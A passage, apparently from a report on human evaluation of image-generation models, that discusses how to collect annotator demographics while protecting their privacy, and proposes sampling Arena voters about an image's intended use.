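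Personal background is harder to report because collecting it can threaten annotators' privacy. *GenScale* (2026) didn't require annotators to give demographic details, and *DynT2I-Eval* (2026) collected no sensitive ones. An anonymous code for each annotator may be enough for many purposes. In Raj's data, age, gender, education and other traits explained almost none of the differences in how people used the scale. But these traits can be essential for particular images, such as the one in DIVE that Black annotators rated differently from everyone else. A reasonable compromise is to make demographic questions optional and publish only broad groups.

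The intended use is the easiest missing information to collect. Before showing the two pictures, Arena could ask one in 20 voters, chosen at random, what the image is for. With 2.2 million votes, that would give about 110,000 votes with a known use. Asking might make people judge differently, but Arena could check by comparing their votes with those of voters who weren't asked.
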